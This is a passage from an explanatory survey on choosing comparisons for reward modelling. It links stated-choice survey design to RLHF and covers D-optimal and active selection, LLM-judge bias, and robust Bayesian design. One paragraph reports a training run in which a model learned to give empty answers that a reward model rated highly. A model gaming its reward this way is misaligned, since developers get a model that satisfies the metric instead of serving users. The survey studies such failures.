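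Averaging a design over candidate models protects only against the models included. It improves precision under each of them but does not correct the estimates if the researcher fits the wrong one. General criteria for choosing between several models go further by favoring tasks on which the models' predictions differ.

### When the design changes the answers

All these calculations assume that people answer the same way whichever tasks they see. Efficient designs tend to offer options that are similarly appealing, which makes choosing harder. Iles and Rose (2014), in *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country*, tested the effect on 623 people in rural Uttar Pradesh, India, almost half of whom said they were illiterate. Respondents chose between healthcare providers to treat a fever. Each person received tasks from either an orthogonal design or an efficient one, whose priors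 came from a pilot survey of 16 people.

The efficient design reduced the calculated D-error by 6%, from 0.222 to 0.208, but illiterate respondents who received it ignored more of the attributes. In the basic analysis of all the answers, the orthogonal design produced larger ratios of estimate to standard error for most weights. The efficient design did better once Iles and Rose accounted for ignored attributes, and among people who had recently had a fever.

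A 6% reduction in variance makes standard errors only about 3% smaller. Harder tasks can cancel that gain by making people choose more randomly, which shrinks the fitted weights. If every weight shrinks by more than 3%, the estimates become less precise relative to their size.

Some effects even had opposite signs in the two designs. In the efficient design, a positive recommendation made people more likely to choose a private doctor, with a weight of 0.324. In the orthogonal design, the weight was −0.322, and both weights were statistically significant. Random choices alone would pull both weights towards zero, so they can't explain the reversal.

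*On the impact of decision rule assumptions in experimental designs* (Van Cranenburgh, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with 3,579 people in Germany. Each person completed 12 tasks, choosing between packages of coastal protection against climate change for either the Baltic or the North Sea. Within each coast, the researchers randomly assigned people to a design made for choices based on utility or one made for a mixture of utility and regret.

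Unlike in the earlier Dutch result, the utility design didn't make people's choices look more like utility maximisation. But several estimates depended on the design. The weight on payment was 28% smaller with the mixed design than with the utility design for the Baltic, and 22% smaller for the North Sea. People's willingness to pay for higher dykes is the weight on higher dykes divided by the weight on payment. In the utility model, it was 3.1 times as high with the mixed design for the Baltic, and 1.5 times as high for the North Sea. The Baltic ratio is imprecise because the utility design estimated the dyke weight poorly. The difference in the payment weight is much clearer, at more than three standard errors on both coasts.

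The researchers also looked for tasks that encouraged people to use a particular rule. They repeatedly split each person's tasks into two random halves, fitted a utility model to one half and a regret model to the other, and recorded which splits fitted best. Some tasks consistently suited one rule, and in the utility design the pattern was similar on both coasts, with a correlation of 0.54. The effects were small, and they found no feature these tasks shared.

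Neither field test can show whether the tasks changed people's behaviour or a wrong model fitted different tasks differently. If the tasks did change behaviour, a design with easier tasks might help. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, a study of surveys about health states, recommends giving both options the same level on some attributes so that respondents ignore fewer of them. An attribute with the same level in both options provides no direct information about its weight, so this design gives up some theoretical efficiency in exchange for more careful answers.

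### How much do these surveys resemble the labelling of AI answers?

The problem of wrong priors also applies to human feedback, because a choice between two answers follows the same equation as a choice between two trips. The regret problem can arise only when judges see three or more answers at once, as when they rank four answers to the same prompt. With two options, each attribute contributes max(0, a) − max(0, −a) = a to the difference in regret, so regret and utility predict the same choices.

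The biggest difference between the transport survey and comparisons of AI answers is the number of features. Walker and colleagues had 200 tasks to estimate one value, so even a random design covered most of the possible trade-offs between time and money. A few hundred comparisons can't cover the directions in a space of 4,096 features. The fact that random tasks worked well in the transport survey is therefore little evidence of how well random comparisons of AI answers would work.

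Removing dominated comparisons is also harder. A cheaper, faster trip is clearly better, but nobody knows in advance whether increasing one number in an embedding makes an answer better. A developer would have to use an existing reward model or an LLM judge to identify one-sided comparisons, and its mistakes would affect which comparisons people see.

Economists can also construct whichever options they need. To study values of time around $50 an hour, they can write a task that trades time for money at about that rate. Developers mostly choose from answers that a language model has already produced. If few of those answers are accurate but rude, for example, it is hard to separate the value of accuracy from that of politeness.

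A stated choice survey describes each option with a short list of attributes, and the fitted model usually includes all of them. A judge who compares two long AI answers can react to anything in the text, including qualities that a weighted sum of embedding numbers represents poorly. The model is therefore more likely to be wrong for AI answers than for these surveys, where estimates already changed with the design. Comparing long answers is also more demanding, so if close choices led some survey respondents to ignore part of the information, they could lead judges to do the same.

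## Do carefully chosen comparisons beat random ones for language models?

If a simulated judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, an optimal design can match random selection with less than a third of the labels. The gains are much less certain when people supply the labels. In one experiment with human scores, D-optimal selection of comparisons did no better than random selection, although it had worked well in simulation.

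Fitting a reward to human comparisons goes back to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, note that later researchers mostly studied how to train on the comparisons and rarely which ones to collect. Developers typically have a language model write several answers to each prompt, then pick two at random for a person to compare.

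### Choosing all the comparisons in advance

Scheid and colleagues choose pairs by optimal design instead of at random. They start by spreading the labeling budget evenly over all pairs of answers to the same prompt. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm then repeatedly shifts some of the budget to the pair with the largest scaled variance, until the design is close to D-optimal. Annotators receive all the chosen pairs in one batch, and the researcher fits the reward once. The best pairs often include a bad answer, because comparing an excellent answer with a very different one reveals more about the weights than comparing it with another excellent answer whose embedding is nearly identical.

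They measure success by regret. They use the fitted reward to pick an answer to each prompt. The regret is the largest gap, across all prompts, between the true score of the best candidate answer and that of the answer picked. They prove an upper limit on this regret, and that no method can guarantee a limit that is lower by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

Mukherjee and colleagues extend the idea to longer lists, where a judge ranks several answers to one prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, so it adds six feature differences to the information matrix. They prove a version of Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem for lists. The design that maximises the determinant also minimises the largest total scaled variance of the differences within any one list, and this minimum is again d. With two answers per list, the result reduces to the ordinary theorem.

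Both designs leave out the weights w, which measure how unpredictable each verdict is. The proofs assume that every embedding and the vector θ have length at most 1. Score gaps then can't exceed 2, so no answer beats another more than 88% of the time, and w stays between about 0.10 and 0.25. Leaving out w therefore misstates the information in a comparison by a factor of at most 2.4. If the pool contains comparisons that one answer wins 99% of the time, the assumption fails and the factor can reach 25.

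### Choosing in the light of earlier labels

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) keeps the weights and also chooses who judges each comparison. In its model, each judge has a consistency β for each type of question and prefers the first answer with probability σ(βxᵀθ). A judge with a β of 0 picks at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the higher-scoring answer. Each label adds β²wxxᵀ to the information matrix. At each step, the method calculates the determinant for every combination of comparison and judge, collects a label for the best combination, and refits θ.

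The most consistent judge isn't always the most informative. For example, suppose two answers' scores differ by 3. A judge with a consistency β of 2 picks the better answer 99.8% of the time, so its label reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap. A judge with a β of 0.8 picks the better answer 92% of the time, and its label gives about five times as much information about the gap.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the classical criteria to a nonlinear reward model. It is a small neural network with three hidden layers that takes a language model's embedding of the prompt and answer as input. They treat the output of the last hidden layer as the features and calculate w from the current model's predictions. They retrain the whole network after each batch of labels, so the features change between batches.

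Finding the batch with the largest determinant among 20,000 candidates would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues start with a design that includes every candidate and calculate how fast the determinant would fall if each one's share shrank. This is equivalent to ranking the candidates by w times xᵀM⁻¹x, with M computed from the whole pool. In a two-dimensional illustration, the method selected varied points and used many of them as anchors, often comparing one anchor with several other points.

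Scheid, Mukherjee, Liu and their colleagues all assume that the preference model is correct when they prove their guarantees. Shen and colleagues don't prove such a guarantee, but they use the same information matrix, which measures precision only under a correct model. Liu and colleagues warn that the estimated reward may be systematically biased if the embedding can't express what people care about.

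Liu and colleagues tested their method with wrong values of β by adding random errors of up to 3 to true values between 0 and 2 before choosing comparisons and judges. The method remained stable. But the errors affected only which labels the method collected, so the test is more like using a wrong prior in a choice survey than using a wrong preference model.

### Is the winner already clear?

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) criticises D- and G-optimality for a different reason. Both criteria reward precise estimates even for comparisons where the better answer is already clear.

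Suppose the estimated score gap is 3 in one comparison, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.5, and 0.2 in another, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7. A researcher who follows the G-criterion would try to narrow the first interval because it is wider. But that whole interval is above zero, so the winner of the first comparison is already almost certain. The second interval includes zero, so either answer could be better.

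Zhao and Jun therefore choose the shares ξ that minimise the largest value of

√(xᵀM(ξ)⁻¹x) / |xᵀθ|.

The numerator is the scaled standard error of the score gap, and the G-criterion uses only this part. The denominator is the gap itself, so a close comparison needs a more precise estimate than a lopsided one.

The two approaches can lead to very different designs. Suppose the pool has two comparisons with unrelated features and score gaps of 1 and 0.1. The D-optimal design gives each of them half the labels, while Zhao and Jun's criterion gives nearly 99% to the close one. They also analyse a pool of d unrelated comparisons, where one gap is a small ε and the rest are 1. To identify every winner, a G-optimal method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

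This calculation requires θ, so Zhao and Jun offer two practical methods. The first works in rounds and drops comparisons once their winners are clear. Its final confidence formula is valid only if earlier verdicts don't influence which comparisons the researcher labels, so the method ends by collecting fresh labels for every comparison it chose in the main rounds. This can nearly double the number of labels. Zhao and Jun prove that the method identifies every winner with high probability. If no score gap is very large, the main term in the number of labels is close to the lowest any method could achieve.

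The second method is simpler. It always asks about the comparison with the largest value of

(half-width of the confidence interval) − |estimated gap|.

In the example with the two intervals, this is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 for the first comparison and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so the method selects the second.

One objection is that mistakes about close comparisons often matter little. With a gap of 0.1, judges prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time, so spending 99% of the budget to identify it seems wasteful. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than pick a winner. A model that finds the best of three answers but ranks the other two in the wrong order still has zero regret. They leave open how such mistakes affect the language model that developers eventually train.

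Their guarantees also assume a correct preference model, and the method depends heavily on that assumption. In the earlier cycle, 1,000 labels comparing A with B and B with C gave a confidence interval of 64% to 74% for A's chance of beating C, although the true chance was 40%. Given those labels, Zhao and Jun's second method would treat the comparison between A and C as the most settled of the three.

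### What can each source of labels reveal?

The source of the labels determines which modelling errors an experiment can detect. If researchers simulate verdicts from the same model that they fit, there are no such errors to detect. If a reward model supplies the verdicts by scoring each answer, the fitted model can be wrong because the scores may not be a weighted sum of the features. But a single set of scores can't produce cycles or disagreement between judges. A language model that compares two answers directly may also be inconsistent or favour the answer shown first. Only human labels can contain all the departures described earlier, including disagreements between people.

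Mukherjee and colleagues tested their D-optimal design on simulated labels. They took 2,000 questions, each with two answers, from an Anthropic dataset and represented every question–answer pair by 36 features. They fitted θ to the dataset's human labels and generated new labels from the fitted model. The design ordered the answers as accurately after 300 labels as the next-best methods, including random selection, did after 1,000.

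A repeat of the experiment used 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with five answers per question and 100 features. This time, 150 simulated rankings worked as well as 500 from the closest rival, a method that always asks about the comparison with the least certain prediction. These are large reductions, but the experiments can't show the harm from a wrong preference model because the model was correct by construction.

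A simulation can be more informative if the researchers deliberately violate the model's assumptions. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) did this for ranking items such as school essays. When they replaced 30% of the simulated verdicts with coin tosses, the rankings hardly changed at moderate noise levels. This is a mild test, because coin tosses reduce the fitted score gaps but favour neither item, and it doesn't cover omitted features or cyclic preferences.

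Shen and colleagues used reward models to label comparisons. They trained on answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round they drew 500 prompts, formed 20,000 candidate comparisons and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them. They tested eight ways of choosing which comparisons to label, including random selection. The two D-optimal methods performed best and varied least between runs, both at ranking answers and at picking the best of 500 answers to a prompt. One of the two also took earlier labels into account.

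The D-optimal methods did better with smaller batches, since the researchers could then update the network more often. All eight methods generally learned faster when the pool also included comparisons between answers to different prompts.

This is better evidence than a simulation with a known θ, because the judge's scores needn't fit the small network exactly. But Shen and colleagues retrained all the layers of that network after each batch, so it could adapt to the scores better than a fixed weighted sum. They suspect their method works because language models' embeddings are already nearly linear in the qualities that matter. If so, the model error in their experiment was small.

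### Two experiments with human labels

Liu and colleagues tested the same methods in a simulation and on human data. The simulation had five features, 20 judges, 10,000 candidate comparisons and a budget of 1,000 labels. The human data came from PRISM, where people had scored several answers to the same question. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons and set aside a fifth for testing. They took 3,072 features from a language model with 7 billion parameters and set a budget of 5,000 labels.

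They then used each fitted reward to choose one answer to every question, and averaged the scores people had given those answers. The table shows this average for batches of 50 and 100 labels. For the simulation, the table shows the average distance between the estimated and the true θ when the methods chose one label at a time.

| What the method chooses | Simulation, error in θ | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
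|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and judges, D-optimal | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Judges only, D-optimal | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only, D-optimal | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Comparisons only, D-optimal without w | 1.84 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Comparisons only, least certain first | 1.99 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, all three methods that choose only comparisons reduced the error by 40 to 55%. On PRISM, none clearly beat random selection, and asking about the least certain comparison first was 2.5 to 3.2 points worse.

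The small differences may be noise. Batch size shouldn't affect random selection, yet the two PRISM scores for random selection differ by 0.6 points. D-optimal selection scored 0.3 and 0.8 points below random selection, so the data don't firmly establish that it is worse. However, the large gain seen in the simulation did not appear here.

The results were similar on nine sets of test comparisons from RewardBench, a public collection for testing reward models. The D-optimal choice of comparisons beat random selection on four of the nine sets with batches of 50, but did worse than random selection on all nine with batches of 100. Choosing both comparisons and judges beat random selection on all nine sets with batches of 50 and on eight with batches of 100.

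A wrong preference model would explain why the advantage disappeared on PRISM. The D-optimal design still reduces the variance, but it may also move the estimate towards a worse best-fitting parameter. But the simulation also had 200 labels for each feature, while the PRISM experiment had fewer than two. Liu and colleagues also had to estimate β for PRISM, and choosing many labels at once can produce batches of similar comparisons. Batches alone did little harm in the simulation, where the error when choosing only comparisons was 1.34 with batches of 50 and 1.46 with batches of 100. The PRISM experiment can't distinguish between the remaining explanations.

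The advantage of choosing judges is also hard to interpret. PRISM participants scored answers only in their own conversations, so the dataset has no human verdict for most of the judge-comparison pairs the method could choose.

Zhao and Jun tested their second method on the human verdicts in Anthropic's data. They used fixed embeddings from a 2-billion-parameter language model, fitted only the last layer of weights, and chose labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, their method predicted held-out human verdicts more accurately than random selection, D-optimal selection and three other methods.

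They also used the fitted rewards to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the picks. Their method was ahead of all five competing methods at three budgets. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

D-optimal selection did well early in these runs but improved little near the end. Uncertainty sampling, which always selects the comparison with predicted odds closest to even, started slowly and eventually almost caught up with Zhao and Jun's method. Zhao and Jun attribute the D-optimal slowdown to the method not using the labels already collected. Their results also fit another explanation, that the model is wrong. In the earlier parabola example, the D-optimal design also lost its lead as the number of measurements grew.

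Uncertainty sampling did much worse in a simulation with 100 comparisons and 15 features. Zhao and Jun designed the simulation so that the 40 closest comparisons differed from each other almost entirely along one direction. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on those 40, which gave little information about the other directions.

### Random selection in online training

The experiments so far evaluated the fitted reward. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead trained language models directly. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and makes the language model more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the rejected one. The training was online, meaning that the comparisons always used answers the current version of the model had just written.

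The four trained models were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions, with about 10,000 comparisons for each. The judges were three reward models (the weak DeBERTa, the strong Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. No humans labeled comparisons during training.

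Random selection gave every pair of answers the same chance. The active method had two steps:

- It kept the prompts with the highest entropy, which are those where the model is least sure what to write.
- Among those prompts, it kept the pairs with the largest margin. DPO implies a score for each answer, based on how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training, and the margin is the difference between two such scores.

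Oh and colleagues measured the win rate, or how often the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. They also tested the models on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to see whether training had damaged their general abilities. They ran each of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model three times with each method. The table shows the number of combinations in which each method had the higher average win rate.

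| Judge | Combinations | Random selection higher | Active selection higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 versions | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Many of these differences are tiny, and Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has no consistent advantage. But active selection did consistently worse with GPT-5 judges, where random selection was ahead in all six combinations, by 3 to 19 percentage points. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained to follow instructions, active selection produced win rates of 49 to 52%, almost no improvement over the starting model, while random selection produced 53 to 58%.

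Active selection was also much slower. One cycle of choosing comparisons and updating the model took 181 seconds instead of 9, which Oh and colleagues consider hard to justify. The delay matters most when a machine does the judging and labels are cheap. If each batch needs hours of work from trained annotators, three minutes of computing adds little to the cost, and even a modest saving in labels could outweigh it.

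### When active selection prevented collapse

Training sometimes went badly wrong. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average answer length fell from 206 characters to zero, while the win rate rose above 70%. The model had learned to give empty answers, which this judge rated above most of the starting model's answers.

Oh and colleagues find the clearest benefit of active selection here. When they trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with two of the judges, random selection reduced the average benchmark result by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with the other, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The table lists every combination in which either method lost more than 9 points on average.

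| Task and judge | Model | Change with random selection | Change with active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| Instructions, Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | −9.4 |
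| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Active selection avoided the large loss in four of these combinations but not in two. In the remaining one, only active selection led to a large loss. The benefit may be real, but each average covers just three runs, and they vary so much that a single collapsed run could explain most of the losses. Oh and colleagues therefore describe active selection as a possible way to reduce variance when training is fragile, and they don't recommend it as a default.

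### How much does this count against optimal design?

Oh and colleagues tested an active method that selects pairs with a large margin, where the model gives one answer a high probability of winning, rather than a D-optimal design. The information matrix gives such pairs a low weight w, and Zhao and Jun's method would also give them low priority unless the estimates were very imprecise. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, D-optimal selection did better than a largest-margin method. Some of Oh and colleagues' poor results may therefore come from how the pairs were chosen. They acknowledge that they tested only one active method and that others, such as those that select diverse comparisons, may behave differently.

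Oh and colleagues offer two reasons why random selection is so hard to beat. First, a modern language model has learned most of what it needs before it sees any comparisons, so training on them mainly adjusts its style. Second, a pool of the model's own fresh answers is varied and relevant, so even random pairs are informative. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't isolate either one, as they could have by, for instance, giving the same model a narrower pool. They also point out that models with 70 billion parameters or more might behave differently.

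Neither reason involves a wrong preference model. Misspecification could still contribute, because random pairs of the current model's answers come from nearly the same distribution as the answers that training is about to change. As explained earlier, a sample like this gives the best fit on those answers, whatever the preference model gets wrong. An active method gives up this match to get more informative labels. But the advantage of a matching sample may be small in Oh and colleagues' experiments, because training adjusts many of the language model's internal weights, which makes the fitted model much more flexible than a weighted sum of fixed features.

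## Does choosing comparisons actively make the errors worse?

A wrong model overrates some answers and underrates others, and so does a biased judge. These errors may cancel over the whole candidate pool, so that a random sample still gives roughly the right weights, but not over the comparisons that an active method selects. In that case, active selection adds an error that random selection would have avoided, and collecting more labels doesn't remove it.

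Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, express this as an exact identity. Let δ be an LLM judge's error on a comparison: the probability that the judge prefers the first answer, minus the probability that a person does. Let b be the average of δx over the labelled comparisons, where x is again the comparison's features. If b is zero, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the judge's verdicts converges to the weights that describe people. If b isn't zero, it converges to other weights. The identity is

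b(selected) = b(pool) + average over the pool of (ω − 1)δx,

where ω is a comparison's share of the labels divided by its share of the pool. Random selection makes ω equal to 1 everywhere, so the last term vanishes. An active method makes ω large for some comparisons and zero for many others. If the errors on the favoured comparisons mostly point the same way, the last term moves the fitted weights.

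Here is an invented example with two groups of comparisons. Suppose people like longer answers, and every extra hundred words adds 0.5 to the log-odds. In 80% of the pool the two answers differ by 100 words, and people pick the longer one 62% of the time. In the other 20% they differ by 200 words, and people pick the longer one 73% of the time. An LLM judge picks the longer answer 57% and 83% of the time, so it is 5 points too low in the large group and 10 points too high in the small one. With length measured in hundreds of words, the contributions to b are

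0.8 × (−0.05) × 1 = −0.04 and 0.2 × 0.10 × 2 = +0.04.

They cancel. A model fitted to randomly chosen verdicts converges to the correct weight of 0.5, although the judge is wrong about every comparison.

But a label on a 200-word difference carries more than three times as much information as one on a 100-word difference. If an active method gives each group half the labels, b rises to 0.075 and the fitted weight converges to 0.66. The D-optimal design for this single weight puts all the labels on the 200-word differences, and the fitted weight then converges to 0.80.

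The same reasoning applies to human labels if the preference model is wrong. Let δ be the true probability minus the model's prediction, using the weights that best fit the pool. The average b(pool) is always zero because maximum likelihood chooses the weights that make it zero. Any selection that favours errors in one direction makes the average nonzero.

Du and colleagues also show that the weights shift by b divided by the average information per label, where the average is taken along the path from the right weights to the wrong ones. A more informative set of comparisons therefore isn't automatically more biased, because b is divided by a larger number. In the example, labelling only the 200-word differences raises b to 0.20. The average information is 0.67, so the weights shift by 0.30.

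### Are near-ties riskier?

Many active methods favor comparisons that the current model predicts will be close to even. Du and colleagues don't examine whether favoring such comparisons itself raises the risk, so the following is an inference from the identity.

A judge's bias changes the verdict most often when the comparison is close. Suppose an LLM judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer answer. This raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 62% in an even comparison, but only from 95% to 97% in one it already wins easily. A label on the even comparison also carries about five times as much information for the same features. The shift in the weights is this error divided by the information, so the larger error and the greater information roughly cancel. If the judge is careless and sometimes answers at random, close comparisons are safer, because random verdicts distort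 nearly certain comparisons the most.

Actively choosing comparisons can make the errors worse because of which near-ties the method selects. When there are several features, the informative near-ties are trade-offs, such as an accurate but curt answer against a friendly but vague one. If the friendly answer is usually longer, a judge that favours length makes the same mistake in nearly every selected comparison. The rest of the pool, where accurate answers are sometimes long, might have offset this bias.

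The method must also use its current weights to decide which comparisons are near-ties. In the earlier survey about the value of time, a design based on a wrong guess seemed to confirm that guess. Preferring near-ties therefore seems riskier when judges disagree or when their bias correlates with the trade-off, and less risky when the main problem is carelessness.

### A design that allows for the judge's bias

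Du and colleagues propose to estimate the judge's bias together with people's preferences, and to choose comparisons that can tell the two apart. People follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the LLM judge prefers the first answer with probability

σ(xᵀθ + Wᵀa).

*W* is a short list of features that predict when the judge disagrees with people, and *a* contains their weights. *a* is a nuisance parameter, which means we have to estimate it even though we aren't interested in its value. Some human labels are necessary because the judge's verdicts alone may not let us distinguish *θ* from *a*.

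The information about θ that remains after estimating a is

A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ,

where A is the information about θ if the bias were known, D is the information about a, and C measures how much the two overlap. C has another role too: it gives the rate at which b changes as the judge's bias changes. Comparisons that confuse preference with bias are thus the same ones that expose a fit which ignores the bias. The new method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, uses this reduced information to choose the comparisons. It also gives more weight to errors in θ that would do more harm to the language model trained on the reward.

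One of their examples has two types of comparison, one with x = 4 and W = 2, the other with x = 2 and W = −4. A design that ignores the overlap assigns every judge label to the first type because its x is larger. But those labels determine only 4θ + 2a, and any value of θ fits them with a suitable a, so they add no information about θ to the human labels. Assigning a third of the judge labels to the second type makes it possible to separate θ from a and, when there are as many human labels as judge labels, cuts the expected loss by more than half.

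Ignoring the overlap can make active selection worse than random selection. In a simulation with three types of comparison, the expected loss multiplied by the number of judge labels was about 1.14 for the design that ignored the overlap, 0.53 for random selection and 0.43 for the nuisance-adjusted design. All three used the same final fit, which modelled the bias correctly, so these differences come from lost precision.

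Leaving the bias out of the model is far worse. In another simulation, with 3,840 judge labels, Du and colleagues varied the number of features in W and compared each model's predicted loss with its actual loss. The losses are again multiplied by the number of labels.

| Features in the model of the judge's bias | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 27.56 |
| One, which is correct | 0.69 | 0.70 |
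| Two, one of them unnecessary | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Six, enough to fit any bias | 4.00 | 4.02 |

The model that did not account for bias predicted the smallest loss but had the largest. The model with six features was correct, but it was so flexible that any verdict could be explained by bias, which made the judge's labels useless. Including an unnecessary feature did little harm.

### The test on Chatbot Arena

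Du and colleagues then used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena with archived verdicts from 17 LLM judges. They tested 15 combinations of five human budgets, from 32 to 512 labels, and three judge budgets of 256, 512 and 1,024, and repeated everything over 15 random splits of the data. They represented people's preferences with two features, learned separately for each judge. Two more features represented the judge's bias: a constant, which captures a preference for whichever answer comes first, and a learned score.

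The active methods and random selection all started from the same estimate and ended with the same kind of fit. The table also includes that starting estimate and a fit that used only the new human labels.

| Method | Regret (×10⁻³) | Held-out human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Random selection | 4.88 | 58.22% |
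| Entropy (closest to even first) | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Same as the new design, but ignoring the overlap | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Nuisance-adjusted | 1.99 | 58.27% |

D-optimal selection halves the regret of random selection, and the nuisance-adjusted design lowers it by another 19%. Accuracy on held-out human choices hardly differs. The nuisance-adjusted design is 0.05 percentage points ahead of random selection (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17), and D-optimal selection is slightly behind it.

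The two measures disagree partly because accuracy changes only when the predicted winner changes. Log loss also depends on the predicted probabilities, and its average on held-out choices is better with the new design than with random selection (0.6699 against 0.6727). The gain is small, given that always predicting 50% would score 0.6931.

But the regret figures also depend on a reference reward, which Du and colleagues fitted to 8,575 earlier human comparisons. Regret here is the loss from training towards the fitted reward instead of this reference, so a low regret shows that a method came close to the earlier fit. If the two preference features leave out something people care about, the reference omits it too. The held-out choices test more directly whether the reward describes people, and they give little reason to prefer any of the better methods.

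Entropy selection did worse than collecting no new labels at all, more likely because of lost precision than because of errors on near-ties. The final fit started from the initial estimate but didn't include the 128 comparisons behind it, so a set of uninformative labels could replace a fair estimate with a noisy one. With only two preference features, many near-ties are pairs of answers whose features barely differ, and these provide almost no information. The fit to new human labels alone did even worse, although it involved no LLM judge.

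The advantage over D-optimal selection also shrinks as the judge budget grows. With 1,024 judge labels, the confidence interval for the difference in regret includes zero at all five human budgets, and D-optimal selection is slightly ahead at the two largest. The new design has lower average regret than the one that ignores the overlap for 15 of the 17 judges, and nine of the confidence intervals exclude zero. The largest gains are for three judges for which bias and preference are almost impossible to tell apart under the simpler design.

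These experiments also fit only four parameters, using at least 256 judge labels, which is far from the setting of a reward model with thousands of features. They show that D-optimal selection needn't make a biased judge's errors worse when the final fit models the bias well, but not what happens when developers treat the judge's verdicts as human ones.

### When the model of the bias is wrong

The nuisance-adjusted design relies on W, which developers have to learn from earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. If W is wrong, the design can send labels to comparisons that separate preference from bias only on paper. Du and colleagues derive an approximate expected loss of

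Φ/n + K/m,

where n is the number of new judge labels and m the number of earlier comparisons used to learn W. Φ is the cost of estimating θ with a known W, and K is the cost of errors in W. Both depend on the design. The new design can have a lower Φ and a higher K than its rival, and it then loses whenever n/m is large enough for the second term to outweigh the first.

The reversal appeared in the simulation with three types of comparison, which used 960 judge labels and 960 human labels. The table shows the loss of the nuisance-adjusted design minus the loss of the design that ignores the overlap, with the difference multiplied by 960.

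| Earlier comparisons used to learn the bias | Difference in loss |
|---|---|
| 240 | +1.59 |
| 480 | +0.77 |
| 960 | −0.04 |
| 1,920 | −0.45 |

With 240 earlier comparisons the more sophisticated design was clearly worse. The two were level at 960, and the new one won at 1,920.

In the Chatbot Arena test, conditions favoured the new design because Du and colleagues had 8,575 earlier comparisons, which they don't count in the budget, and at most 1,024 new judge labels. A developer who already has 8,575 human labels could fit the reward to them directly, as Du and colleagues did to obtain the reference. The method makes more sense if one learned model of a judge's bias can serve many later projects, but the bias would then have to stay the same as the prompts and answers change.

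### Bayesian designs for models that may be wrong

A developer may not know enough about the errors to model them, so some statisticians try to make the selection of data more robust, mostly within Bayesian experimental design. In that approach, the experimenter starts with a probability distribution over the model's parameters, picks the measurement expected to narrow it most, updates the distribution, and repeats. The experimenter relies on the model both to choose the data and to interpret them.

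Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error on test cases into three parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best function the model allows for the test cases, and f̂ the function fitted to the selected data. Then the mean squared error is the average of

(f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄).

The first term is the model's unavoidable error, and the second is the estimation error. The last term is positive when the two errors tend to point in the same direction, which Tang and colleagues call amplification, and negative when they tend to offset each other.

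They also prove an upper bound that multiplies the model's squared error by the largest ratio of a case's frequency in the test data to its frequency in the training data. For example, if a type of comparison makes up 10% of use but 1% of the labels, this factor is at least 10. The bound is not useful for a type that never receives a label, because the ratio is then infinite.

The method scores each possible measurement by multiplying three numbers. The first is the expected information. The second is higher when the measurement makes the training data resemble the test data. The third is meant to favour places where new data would reduce amplification. This third number depends on f̄, which is unknown, so the method replaces f̄ with a second function, trained to fit the same data while disagreeing with the current predictions. It then favours places where this function and the current predictions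 differ.

This last number has a weak justification. Tang and colleagues state that if f̂ is far enough from f̄, the two errors must have the same sign, which is their condition for a useful measurement. But a large gap doesn't guarantee that the signs match. If the truth is 0, the best model predicts −0.1, and the fitted model predicts 10, then the gap is large but the errors have opposite signs.

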